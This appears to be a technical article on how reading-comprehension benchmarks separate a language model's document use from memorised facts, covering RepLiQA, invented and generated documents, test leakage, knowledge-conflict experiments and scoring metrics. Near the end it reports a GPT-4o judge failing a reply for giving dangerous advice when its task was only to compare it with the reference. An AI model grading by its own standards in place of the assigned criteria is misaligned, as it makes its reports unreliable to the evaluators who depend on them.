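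The positive result for Llama 3 8B needs similar care, because the document seems to have reduced the extra words in its replies as well as supplying facts. Without the document, its exact match was 33.5% but its token recall was 61.0%, which means many of its replies contained the right words along with others. By token recall, its r is 0.26 instead of 0.40.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the instructions changed along with the document. Without a document, the prompt cast the model as an all-knowing genius who was good at trivia. With one, it cast the model as a research assistant and told it to analyse the text using only the information in it. A third run, with the document supplied and the model allowed to use its memory, would have shown how much of GPT-4o's loss came from the instructions. Counting the "UNANSWERABLE" replies would also help.

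### The same models on invented articles

Without the documents, all six models scored below 1% exact match on RepLiQA, whose questions are about invented articles. GPT-4o answered 86.4% of the TriviaQA questions from memory but only 0.7% of the RepLiQA questions. Llama 3 8B answered 33.5% and 0.2%, respectively.

Exact match exaggerates the contrast because many of RepLiQA's reference answers are whole sentences that a model is unlikely to reproduce word for word. Token recall is more informative. GPT-4o's token recall rose from 8.6% without the document to 60.9% with it, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 19.4% to 54.8%.

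Token recall without the document is well above zero because some answers are easy to guess. One question asks what a fictional Dr. Moreno noted about lack of sleep and mental health. Without the article, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that poor sleep raises the risk of disorders such as depression and anxiety, which is almost exactly the reference answer. Another question asks what the banshee is an omen of, and the answer is death both in the article and in real folklore.

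The scores with and without documents also don't cover quite the same questions. Monteiro and colleagues left the unanswerable questions, 21% of the total, out of the no-document runs, but they state no such restriction for the averages with documents. If those averages include the unanswerable questions, a model gets an exact match each time it correctly replies "UNANSWERABLE", which could account for up to 21 of GPT-4o's 25.8 points. The correction would then be only a rough guide. The near-zero scores without documents are still good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the answers, because those runs used only answerable questions.

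The table compares the three kinds of test.

| Test | What raises the score | What lowers the score | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book trivia | Facts in the weights, contamination, solved examples in the prompt | Declining to answer, wording that differs from the key, failure to recall a stored fact | The model can recall facts of this kind. It shows nothing about reading. |
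| TriviaQA with its documents | Recall, reading, and text that prompts recall | Documents that don't settle the question, distracting names, extra words, abstaining as instructed | The model can get the answer somehow. For a model that already knows most of the answers, even the no-document control reveals little about reading. |
| Questions on unseen documents | Reading, and guesses from the wording of the question | Missing the relevant passage, extra words, needless abstention | The model can find and use what is in the document, provided that its no-document score is low. |

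### Closed-book tests in 2026

TriviaQA is now too easy to rank the strongest models, even as a test of memory, and *SimpleQA Verified* describes it as saturated. In 2024 OpenAI released a harder test, SimpleQA, with 4,326 questions mostly about obscure facts, such as how many games Matija Radović played for Hofstra's basketball team in 2017–18. SimpleQA had its own faults, including wrong answers in the key and 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Google's researchers cut it to the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified by removing near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources, and questions that three leading models all answered correctly. Scores still rose quickly, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

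Designers of closed-book tests want facts that the model has had a chance to learn. For the closed-book part of their leaderboard, Cheng and colleagues require Wikipedia to support every answer, because models have probably trained on it. Such a familiar source would ruin a test like RepLiQA, which is meant to measure reading rather than memory.

Willingness to guess still distorts the results. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the 1,000 questions itself, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The average share of questions that models declined fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired its earlier scores. It also suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on the test material.

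AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy and also an index that penalises wrong answers. In the 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%, while GPT-6 Astra leads narrowly on the index, by 44 to 43. The test also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. A 1B model has the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declines nearly everything it doesn't know. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on this test than Opus 4.8, but its rate of such wrong answers rose by 14 points, to 50%.

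TriviaQA is still useful to researchers who need thousands of questions with short answers that a program can check. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) used it closed-book to test a method that keeps sampling answers from a model until the set probably contains a correct one. Such a test needs a model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as the study's 13B model was. Llama 3 8B's score of 33.5% suggests that TriviaQA can also still distinguish between small models. Monteiro and colleagues used it as a set of familiar facts to compare with their invented ones, and here it helps that models can answer the questions without the documents.

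## How are documents made whose facts no model has memorised?

To test how well a model reads when it has trained on much of the web, an experimenter needs documents whose facts aren't on the web. The documents should also resemble the ones people use, and the experimenter needs a reliable way to know the right answers. Most methods meet one or two of these requirements well and the rest badly.

### Children's stories and hidden names

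The simplest method is to pay people to make something up. For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) collected 660 short stories from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Each worker got $2.50 for a story of 150 to 300 words with four multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose fiction so that the answer would usually be in the story and nowhere else. To keep other knowledge out, they used software that blocked submission until every word, apart from names, was on a list of about 8,000 that a seven-year-old probably knows.

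One story is about James the Turtle, who pulls all the pudding off the shelves of a grocery store and then orders 15 bags of fries at a restaurant. One question asks what he did next. He went home without paying, but someone who hadn't read the story could sensibly guess "Ate them", which is also an option. Another question asks what he pulled off the shelves, with the options pudding, fries, food and splinters. Someone who hasn't read the story can rule out splinters and probably fries. An invented story prevents recall, but some questions about it are easier to guess than others.

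Workers had to write at least two questions per story that no single sentence would answer, so that matching words wouldn't be enough. A simple word-matching program by Richardson and colleagues still got 58% of questions right on the larger set of 500 stories, where guessing would give 25%. It chose the option whose words, together with the question's, best matched a stretch of the story. It did almost as well (56%) on the questions meant to need several sentences.

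The stories were also too few to train the neural networks of the time. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, got over a million questions by using real news instead. CNN and the Daily Mail published bullet-point summaries with their articles, and a program turned each bullet point into questions by blanking out one name at a time for the reader to fill in from the article. But a program that had learned the Daily Mail's usual phrasing could fill some blanks without the article. Hermann and colleagues give the headline "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X", where "cancer" is an easy guess.

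"Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend" (2015) replaced every name in its news articles with a numbered marker, so that programs could not answer questions from memorised facts about those names. It also shuffled the numbers each time a program loaded an article, which stopped programs from learning facts about particular markers over many articles. One article reported that the BBC had dropped Jeremy Clarkson, the host of *Top Gear*, after he attacked a producer. In the altered version, the question was which producer would not press charges against "ent212" (Clarkson), and the answer was "ent193" instead of Oisin Tymon.

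Even with the names hidden, a current model would probably recognise the Clarkson story, because the text still describes a television host who lost his job after attacking a producer. But remembering Tymon's name wouldn't be enough, because the model would still have to work out which marker stood for him in this copy of the article. Hiding names is therefore a better defence against recall than it may seem.

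The software has to work out which expressions refer to the same person or thing, and it makes mistakes. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, checked 100 of the CNN questions by hand and found that such mistakes had spoiled 8 of them. In one, about a rapper who cancelled a show, the same group had two different markers. They judged another 17 too ambiguous or too hard for a person to answer with confidence, and noted that the missing names sometimes make an article impossible to follow. A perfect reader would therefore score about 75%, plus any lucky guesses. Their neural network had already reached 73.6%, which left little room to measure further improvement on the dataset.

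### The RepLiQA articles

Monteiro and colleagues returned to paying people to make up documents, this time for adult readers. They hired a company that had 80 to 90 writers in India write 17,954 articles of about 1,000 words on 17 topics, including local news, company policies and folklore. The pay per article was 400 rupees for the writing alone and 620 rupees, or about $7, with the questions, answers and checks included.

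The writers took many of their names from random name generators. According to the company, they then searched online to make sure that the names didn't belong to anyone real. They evidently missed Greenfield University, which is a real university in Kaduna.

Other workers wrote five questions for each article, 89,770 in all, but saw only an automatic summary of it. The company didn't keep the summaries, but new ones it made for ten articles averaged 65% of the original length. Someone who reads a shortened text will want to know things that the full text may or may not contain. A third group looked for the answers in the full articles and marked about a fifth of the questions unanswerable. This is a good way to get unanswerable questions that sound natural, because the person asking didn't know there was no answer.

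Some of the "unanswerable" questions may have answers that were overlooked, because the people who looked for answers got the same pay for marking a question unanswerable as for answering it, and giving up is quicker. Checkers reviewed all the work and at first rejected 5 to 10% of it, so they may have caught some of these mistakes.

Monteiro and colleagues expected the articles to end up in training data eventually, so they tried to delay it. They divided the articles at random into five splits, each with the same mix of topics and about 17,955 questions. The first split came out in June 2024 and the second in December 2024. The others followed at two-month intervals, the last on June 9, 2025. A model that has seen none of them should score about the same on each. A model that trained on the first split but not the last should do better on the first. Monteiro and colleagues call the difference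 the leakage gap:

leakage gap = score on the first split − score on the latest split.

Suppose a model scores 72% on the first split and 65% on the fifth. This 7-point gap is far too large to be chance. The standard error of a model's token recall on the first split is below 0.3 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about one point.

The gap is informative only while the model could have been trained on some splits but not others. The table shows what to expect for three hypothetical models.

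| Training data ends | Splits it may include | Gap between first and fifth splits |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Almost certainly none | About zero |
| January 2025 | First and second | Above zero if the model learned from the first |
| Late 2025 | All five | About zero, however much the model learned |

A gap of zero is therefore no evidence that a model trained on data from after June 2025 has not seen the articles, because all five splits are public and there is no sixth split to compare them with. The no-document control can still detect exposure. If a newer model's exact match without the articles is far above the 2024 scores of under 1%, it has probably trained on the articles or on something derived from them.

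Monteiro and colleagues could have kept the last split secret. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) lists encrypted test files and restricted access among the ways to prevent contamination. But other researchers can't examine a secret test for faults. Running the test on a commercial model also ends the secrecy, at least in part, because it sends the text to the model's provider. For this reason, Monteiro and colleagues count their first split as possibly leaked from May 2024, before its release.

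### Guessable facts and traces of a chatbot

A fact can be missing from the training data and still be easy to guess, like the banshee's omen in the previous section. One question contains its own answer. It asks what act Simon, who won the award for Most Pogo-stick Jumps in a Minute, presented at a warm-up event, and the answer is pogo-stick jumping. The instructions may have encouraged this, because question writers had to include enough detail to identify the article, and each added detail can help a reader guess the answer without the article.

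It is also unclear whether people or language models wrote some of the articles. The company stated that its writers used no language models. But 25 articles end with a note in square brackets such as "Conclusion intentionally not provided as per user instructions", although the writers' instructions never mention leaving out a conclusion. Another 130 contain unfilled placeholders, such as "[Your Company]" and "[Random Date After September 1, 2023]". Monteiro and colleagues ran a detector for machine-written text on the whole collection but considered the results too preliminary to settle the question.

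The notes strongly suggest that some writers pasted in text from a chatbot. The notes and blanks appear in fewer than 1% of the articles, but chatbot text would have gone undetected if the writer deleted such notes before submitting.

A model can't have memorised an attack on Greenfield University that was invented after the model was trained, whether a person or a chatbot invented it. But language models tend to produce likely details, so one model may be good at guessing what another made up. The near-zero scores without the articles suggest that such guesses were rarely exactly right.

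### Yesterday's news

News reports supply new facts every day, so test makers don't have to invent them. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a program that turns these reports into a test without human help. It collects the past 24 hours' articles from 29 news sources. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, picks out facts from each article and writes multiple-choice questions about them. It is told to prefer facts that older training data is unlikely to contain. The same model then checks the questions and discards any that mention "the article", leave out a necessary date or name, or could have more than one answer.

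A run on March 22, 2025 produced 2,350 questions. Writing them cost $2.48 and checking them cost $1.73, for a total of $4.21, or less than a fifth of a cent per question, compared with about $1.50 in pay for each RepLiQA question. Doctoral students in computer science judged 92% of 200 questions clear and unambiguous, and in a separate sample of 100 they found that every answer matched its article.

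The facts are less certain to be new. One question that the students rejected was "When was George Foreman born?" The boxer had died the day before the run, so the articles about him were new, but his date of birth had been public for decades. Li and colleagues also print a sample question about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed. News reports of his stay in hospital with a respiratory infection had mentioned the operation, which took place in 1957. The automatic check looks for unclear wording and doesn't test whether a fact is new, so questions like these can pass it.

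News also continues stories that appear in a model's training data. Another sample question asks what share of GDP Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, had announced for defence as of February 26, 2025. The options are 2.3%, 2.5%, 3% and 7%. The right answer is 2.5%, a target that British politicians had been discussing since at least 2024. A model trained before the announcement couldn't have memorised it but had a good chance of guessing the figure. Testing the model on each day's questions without the document, and with web search turned off, would catch many such cases.

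News articles are published on the public web, so a set of questions goes out of date once a newer model has trained on that week's news. Making another set is easy and costs only $4. But researchers who test on different days then use different questions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Li and colleagues therefore give each set an identifying code that records the date, the model that wrote the questions and its settings, and they ask researchers to report the code and share the questions. A researcher comparing an old model with a new one needs news from after both were trained.

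### Worlds made by a program

A program can also generate the facts themselves. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) does this for a world of imaginary people. Its program builds random family trees, makes random pairs of people friends, and gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby. It then writes a short article about each person from a template, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching."

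The program also builds questions from templates. Some are simple, such as "Who is the friend of David?", while others chain several relations, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" A logic program works out every correct answer from the facts used to make the articles, so no one has to read the articles to find them. A world of 100 people, with its articles and questions, takes about a second to make.

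The same world is unlikely to be generated twice. Fifty people form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and each pair may or may not be friends. That allows 2^1225 different friendship networks, or about 10^369, before counting families, jobs and hobbies. Publishing one world does little harm, since the next test can use another.

Gong and colleagues considered changing facts in real articles instead, but a change in one article can conflict with others. If Mozart's article is changed to say he was born in 2025, the article on Beethoven can no longer say that the two may have met. Altered articles also contradict what a model remembers, so they test more than reading. Gong and colleagues also tried having a language model write the articles, but it introduced factual errors, which can make the logic program's answer wrong.

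The drawback of templates is that the articles are nothing like what people normally read. They are lists of facts in nearly identical sentences, so finding a fact takes little skill with language. The models Gong and colleagues tested answered the easiest questions almost perfectly when they had all the articles. But GPT-4o averaged an F1 of only about 51% in the 50-person worlds, even with worked examples, because a lot of the questions chain together many relations. A low score here probably reflects trouble keeping track of relatives more than trouble reading. Hermann and colleagues warned in 2015 that methods developed on artificial text often failed on real language.

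A newly generated world may have a familiar format even though its facts are new. *PhantomWiki* left it to later work to test whether the method resists memorisation. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) has since used the same generator to train models that search through documents, in a world of 1,000 people. A model trained this way won't have learned who David's friend is in a new world, but it will have had a lot of practice with the sentences and question types. It may do better than a model that reads equally well but lacks that practice. *PhantomEnvironments* also leaves out "how many" questions because a model can too easily earn credit on them without doing the task. Few people have more than three or four brothers, so a small number is often right.

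Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, uses templates to make documents closer to those in office work, such as leases. A program fills a database with landlords, tenants, dates and rents, then writes the leases from it. The templates vary in formality, section order and standard clauses. Questions can cover several documents, such as the total monthly rent on all of one landlord's leases, and the answer comes from the database. A different random starting number gives a new set of leases.

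Roig also makes the documents agree with one another. If a program picked the details of each of 100 staff reviews independently, the same department might have several managers, and a question about who manages it would have no single answer. Real company files are usually more consistent.

Roig claims that success on such documents is necessary but not sufficient for success on real ones, which seems about right. A model that can't find the rent in a tidy template lease will probably struggle with a real one, and even a model that finds it may struggle when a real lease has handwritten changes or a clause that overrides an earlier one.

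### Leaks in older tests and checks on new ones

Tests that stay the same for years leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports on four openly available base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Sometimes it then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, that were not in its input. The experimenters counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole item, including any passage or options, exactly, apart from spacing and capital letters.

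The worst case was Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which wrote out 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. The other three models wrote out none of it. Rates were much lower for the tests closest to this subject, at most 0.3% for TriviaQA and between 1.9% and 3.3% for DROP, a reading test whose questions involve counting and arithmetic. RepLiQA was not among the 20 tests.

The DROP figures may not reflect leaks. DROP has several questions on each passage, so a model could copy the passage it was given and happen to write one of the other questions, especially a common one such as the length of the longest field goal in a football game. If leaks were the cause, ERNIE would probably have the highest rate, but it has the lowest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives a similar caution about WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, on which all four models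 had rates of 12 to 15%.

The low TriviaQA figures aren't very reassuring either, because strict matching finds only the most obvious contamination. A model can memorise an answer such as "dry ice" without being able to reproduce the question.

Developers can try to remove test material before training. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers searched the training data for the 18 tests on which they report results and removed about 89,000 documents. The search can't find paraphrased or translated questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that discussions of a question, parts of its solution and synthetic data based on it can also remain after exact copies are gone. Such a search also doesn't protect tests the developer hasn't thought to look for.

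Some datasets from 2026 start from existing text and use the no-document control to find questions that are new to the models. *SagaScale* (2026) asks about full-length novels and drops any question that at least one of several models answers correctly without the book. On the remaining questions, the best score without the book was 11.7%. That is low enough for the test to be useful, though some of the score may come from half-known answers that the filter missed.

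*SpecRead* (2026), a test on hardware specifications, ran the control on a sample of 60 questions. Without the text, the model scored 0% on one type of question and 30% on another. *SpecRead* concludes that both types require reading, but 30% is too high to ignore, whether it comes from memorised facts or from guessing. The model also had only 3B parameters, and a larger one may have memorised many more facts about hardware.

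## What happens when the document contradicts what the model remembers?

People who write invented documents try to keep the model's memory out of the test. An experimenter can also bring it in deliberately by creating a knowledge conflict, in which the document contradicts what the model remembers. The experimenter can then usually tell from the reply whether the model answered from the document or from its weights.

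### Swapping the answer

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote a program that edits ordinary passages to contradict what a model may remember. One passage says that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan" but doesn't change the question, which asks whom the US fought in World War I. A model that answers from the altered passage should say Taiwan, but the model they tested said Germany.

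This method, entity substitution, works for questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number. Software finds the answer in the passage, identifies its type, and replaces it wherever it appears with another answer of the same type, picked at random from the dataset. Matching the type keeps most passages readable. Longpre and colleagues checked 80 to 100 passages by hand and found 84% of the altered ones fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. The human reader picked out the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals. Some swaps are still absurd. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), which used the same method, "Heartbreak Hotel" became the answer to a question about whom the Lions played on Thanksgiving.

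DisentQA, a dataset and training method that Neeman and colleagues published in 2022, also swaps in false answers of the same type. It adds unrelated and empty passages, according to the survey of related work by Basmov and colleagues. The aim was to train a model to separate its two sources by giving one answer from the passage and one from memory. For the altered war passage, the model should answer Taiwan from the passage and Germany from memory. For an empty passage, it should answer Germany from memory and report that the passage has no answer.

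### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. They sorted its replies to the altered passage into remembered answers, substituted answers and everything else. The memorisation ratio leaves out the last group:

memorisation ratio = remembered / (remembered + substituted).

Suppose a model answered ten questions correctly from the original passages. With the altered passages, it gives the remembered answer to three, the substituted answer to five, and some other answer to two. Its ratio is 3/(3 + 5), or 0.375. Because the ratio leaves out the other answers, a model that gave one substituted answer and nine other answers would have a ratio of 0, the best possible, even though it gave the document's answer only once.

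The models often gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute. The main model, a version of T5 trained on questions that people had typed into Google, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. When a passage was altered so that "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". The correct translation is "the crazy chicken". Some of these failures have little to do with contradiction. Even when the swap only used another name for the same thing, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter, the model gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. In a sample of those answers, 40% were another form of the original that exact-match scoring had rejected.

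The ratio has the same weakness when a model can only copy words from the passage. Such a model can't give a remembered answer that isn't in the passage, so its ratio was close to zero. But it still gave some other answer to at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the swap.

T5's ratio was 27% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in its question-answering training, but only 1.5% on those whose answers hadn't. The ratio also rose with model size. Much of the reliance on memory seems to have been learned in training. A search program chose the training passages, and the worse its choices were, the more the model later ignored the passages it was given, probably because reading passages that often lack the answer does little to help a model during training.

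When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio fell from 27% to 2%. Exact match on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the model also got better at using ordinary passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* also reports low ratios when the search program usually found the answer, though 2 to 15% of replies still came from memory even when every passage had been altered.

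### Fifty facts in three versions

Basmov and colleagues thought contradictions were the wrong way to test reading. For their first experiment, they took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT answered correctly from memory, and used its answers as one-sentence documents. In the supported version, the document says that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. In the contradicting version, it says she fought for immigrants' rights. In the imaginary version, a people called the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, and the question asks what the Zogloxians fought for. The models had to copy the shortest answer from the text, or reply "None" if the text didn't contain one.

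The models are now several years old, but the pattern is still instructive. All of them had perfect or near-perfect scores on the supported version and only slightly lower scores on the imaginary one. Each of the 50 questions was worth two percentage points, so one or two replies could account for that difference. On the contradicting version, GPT-3.5's F1 score was below 70% with both prompts. GPT-4 also scored below 70% with one prompt, but the contradictions hardly affected it with another that required an exact extract from the text. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, each tested with a single prompt, were hardly affected either.

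GPT-4's ability to understand "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights" can't have depended much on which prompt came with it. The prompt more likely changed whether the model was willing to repeat a false statement. A low score on contradictions can therefore reflect unwillingness as well as poor understanding, which is why Basmov and colleagues prefer to test understanding on invented entities. The same models' near-perfect scores on the Zogloxians suggest that they understood such sentences well. (They did much worse when Basmov and colleagues turned the sentences into hypothetical ones.)

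The types of error support this interpretation. On the contradicting version, the models abstained in 93% of the errors and gave the remembered answer in 7%, such as "The Euro" when the text gave the Deutsche Mark as Germany's present currency. They rarely abstained when the same kind of sentence was true or imaginary. A model that abstains because a sentence is false must have understood at least some of it.

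The memorisation ratio can also be misleading because it leaves out abstentions. Suppose a model gives the document's answer to 70 of 100 questions, gives the remembered answer to 2 and abstains on 28. Its ratio is 2/72, or about 0.03, which makes it look almost perfectly faithful to the document, even though it left more than a quarter of the questions unanswered.

### What a contradiction can show

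A good reply to Basmov and colleagues is that a right answer about an invented document shows that the model can use a document, but not that it will use one when it already has an answer. If a company cuts its parental leave from 16 weeks to 12, and the model learned the old figure from a public copy of the staff handbook, the company needs to know which figure the model will give when the new handbook is in its context. Only a document that contradicts the model's memory can test this, so neither a test on Zogloxians nor a handbook that agrees with what the model remembers is enough.

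An experimenter can tell which source a model used even without a contradiction. If a model names Greenfield University as the victim of an invented attack, the name almost certainly came from the article. The experimenter can confirm this by changing the university's name in a second copy and checking whether the answer changes too. Longpre and colleagues used the same kind of swap, but here it creates no knowledge conflict because the model remembers neither version. A contradiction adds evidence about which source the model follows when both offer an answer.

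If a model answers Taiwan, we know it used the altered passage. But it might still have relied on memory when the passage said Germany, and turned to the text only because something looked wrong. If it answers Germany, we don't know whether it missed the claim about Taiwan or rejected it. I would therefore use invented documents to measure reading and contradictions to measure context-faithfulness, and report the two results separately.

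### Different tasks, different effects

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) later showed in *Task Matters* that the size of the effect depends on the task the model is given. They used questions on which published sources disagree. They first asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the rest. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the model, a real passage that contradicted it, or a contradicting passage that GPT-4o had rewritten to be implausible. For example, if a model believed that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

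Several tasks used the same passages. In one, the prompt instructed the model to answer only from the passage, and in another, to ignore the passage and answer from its own beliefs. Both used four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for the five open models.

| Model | Passage only: agrees | Passage only: plausible contradiction | Passage only: implausible contradiction | Memory only: agrees | Memory only: plausible contradiction | Memory only: implausible contradiction |
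|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

Contradictions lowered the scores in both tasks, so the models did not fully ignore their memory or the passage when told to. The newest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, was affected too. Told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages. Told to use only its memory, it scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones. Stronger models released since then may follow such instructions better.

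The memory-only result seems more reliable than the passage-only one. When Sun and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions, Mistral-7B's passage-only accuracy was 54 to 58% with plausible contradictions and 44 to 46% with agreeing passages. This reverses the order in the table, although they describe the overall pattern as unchanged. OLMo2-13B's 25.9% with agreeing passages is about what guessing would give, so its passage-only scores are weak evidence about the effect of contradictions.

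Contradictions did little harm when models only had to copy out the sentence that answered the question. Qwen2.5-14B's F1 was 78.4% with passages that agreed with what it remembered and 81.2% with implausible ones. The models could evidently find the relevant sentence even when it was odd, which supports Basmov and colleagues' distinction between reading a text and accepting it.

Adding an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right made the models follow the passage more. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% when the task was to answer only from the passage, but fell from 25.7% to 4.1% when the task was to answer only from memory.

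### Bare sentences and realistic passages

The realism of the text matters too. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on three datasets, each with supporting, conflicting and irrelevant texts. CounterFact has single false sentences, mostly about capitals. Natural Questions has Wikipedia paragraphs with answers swapped in much the same way as in Longpre and colleagues' work. DRUID has real, unaltered claims and evidence from fact-checking. For a conflicting text, a model gets credit if the first token of its reply matches the answer that the text supports.

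Hagström and colleagues also tested seven ways of changing how much a model relies on the text. One was to choose the best of 12 prompts for each model and dataset. The table shows what percentage of conflicting texts each of three models followed with the default prompt and with the chosen one.

| Model | CounterFact, default | CounterFact, chosen | Natural Questions, default | Natural Questions, chosen | DRUID, default | DRUID, chosen |
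|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25.9 | 98.6 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 4.9 | 95.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 43.2 | 48.7 |
| Command A (111B) | 100.0 | 92.8 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 57.3 | 64.4 |

With the default prompt, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct almost never followed the false sentences in CounterFact. A different prompt raised its score from 4.9% to 95.3%, so the low score wasn't caused by a failure to read. Hagström and colleagues point out that the default prompt contained only the text and an unfinished sentence to complete, so the model had no instruction to treat a false statement about a capital as true.

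The new prompts that produced this gain also made the models more likely to follow text that had nothing to do with the question. When the text was irrelevant, a model was supposed to keep the answer it gave without any text. The 32B model did so 92.6% of the time with the default prompt and 69.1% with the new one, while the 7B model fell from 84.5% to 35.3%.

Better prompts made little difference on Natural Questions, where the default prompt already included instructions and solved examples. The three models scored 76 to 81% with supporting paragraphs and 11 to 22 points lower with conflicting ones, a much smaller drop than the CounterFact result would suggest. The DRUID scores are harder to compare because its "conflicting" group includes evidence too weak to settle the claim, for which the right reply is to abstain.

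### When the document is wrong

Following the document is sometimes the wrong behaviour, though most of these scores treat it as right. Longpre and colleagues also made nonsensical swaps, including one that left a passage saying the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. When they replaced a number or date with a word, T5 kept the remembered answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those it had trained on. They note that a model may have good reason not to rely on such a passage. Counting the remembered answer as a failure would penalise the model for rejecting an obvious mistake.

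An implausible passage in Sun and colleagues' study recommends treating toothache with a few drops of motor oil. If someone with toothache asks what to do, the model shouldn't repeat this as advice. If an editor asks what the passage recommends, the model should say motor oil, preferably with a warning. The document is the same in both cases, so neither Shaier and colleagues' rule that the model should always follow the document nor the opposite rule can suit both users.

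The instructions should specify whether the model should rely on the document or its memory, and what to do if they disagree. For a company handbook, the instructions might be to give the handbook's answer and mention any apparent mistake. A test should also include such a rule and mark replies by it. Without one, as with the default CounterFact prompt, the test measures what the model tends to do when the document contradicts its memory, and neither answer is clearly wrong.

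More forceful instructions do not reliably help. When Sun and colleagues replaced a neutral instruction with one saying "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" a source, Mistral-7B's average score rose from 46.5% to 49.5%, but OLMo2-7B's fell from 44.5% to 30.8%.

If the user hasn't chosen a source, the most helpful reply is often to give both answers and say where they differ. Sun and colleagues tested something close to this by giving models two contradictory passages and telling them to list every correct option. A model that listed only one of the two correct options would have an F1 of about 67%, because its answer would be right but half the correct options would be missing. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7% when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6% when it wasn't, and no other model scored noticeably above 67%. With plausible contradictions, Mistral-7B gave exactly the two correct options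 0.2% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 1.3% of the time.

Models that grade other models' answers can have the same difficulty. One question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The model being graded agreed and repeated the remedies in the passage. GPT-4o, the judge, marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to compare the reply with the reference. On 50 replies, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

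## How are answers scored, and what if the document does not contain the answer?

GPT-4o marked the toothache reply wrong for being dangerous. A program that only compares words would not have made that mistake, but it makes others, some of them worse.

### Counting shared words

Scoring programs usually tidy both texts first. They convert them to lower case and delete punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is then 1 if the reply is identical to the reference answer and 0 if it isn't. The other measures depend on c, the number of words the two texts share, where a repeated word counts only as often as it appears in both:

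precision = c / (number of words in the reply)

recall = c / (number of words in the reference answer)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reference answer to the Greenfield question becomes "ransomware attack on greenfield university", which has five words. Here are three replies a model might give:

- Terse and correct: "The Greenfield University ransomware attack."
- Long and correct: "It was a coordinated ransomware attack on Greenfield University that exposed sensitive data on its students."
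- Long and wrong: "It was the ransomware attack on Lakeside University by a former employee."

After tidying, the long correct reply has 15 words, including all five from the reference. Its precision is 5/15 (0.33) and its recall is 5/5 (1), so its F1 is 2 × 0.33 × 1 / 1.33, or 0.50.

| Reply | Words | Shared words | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
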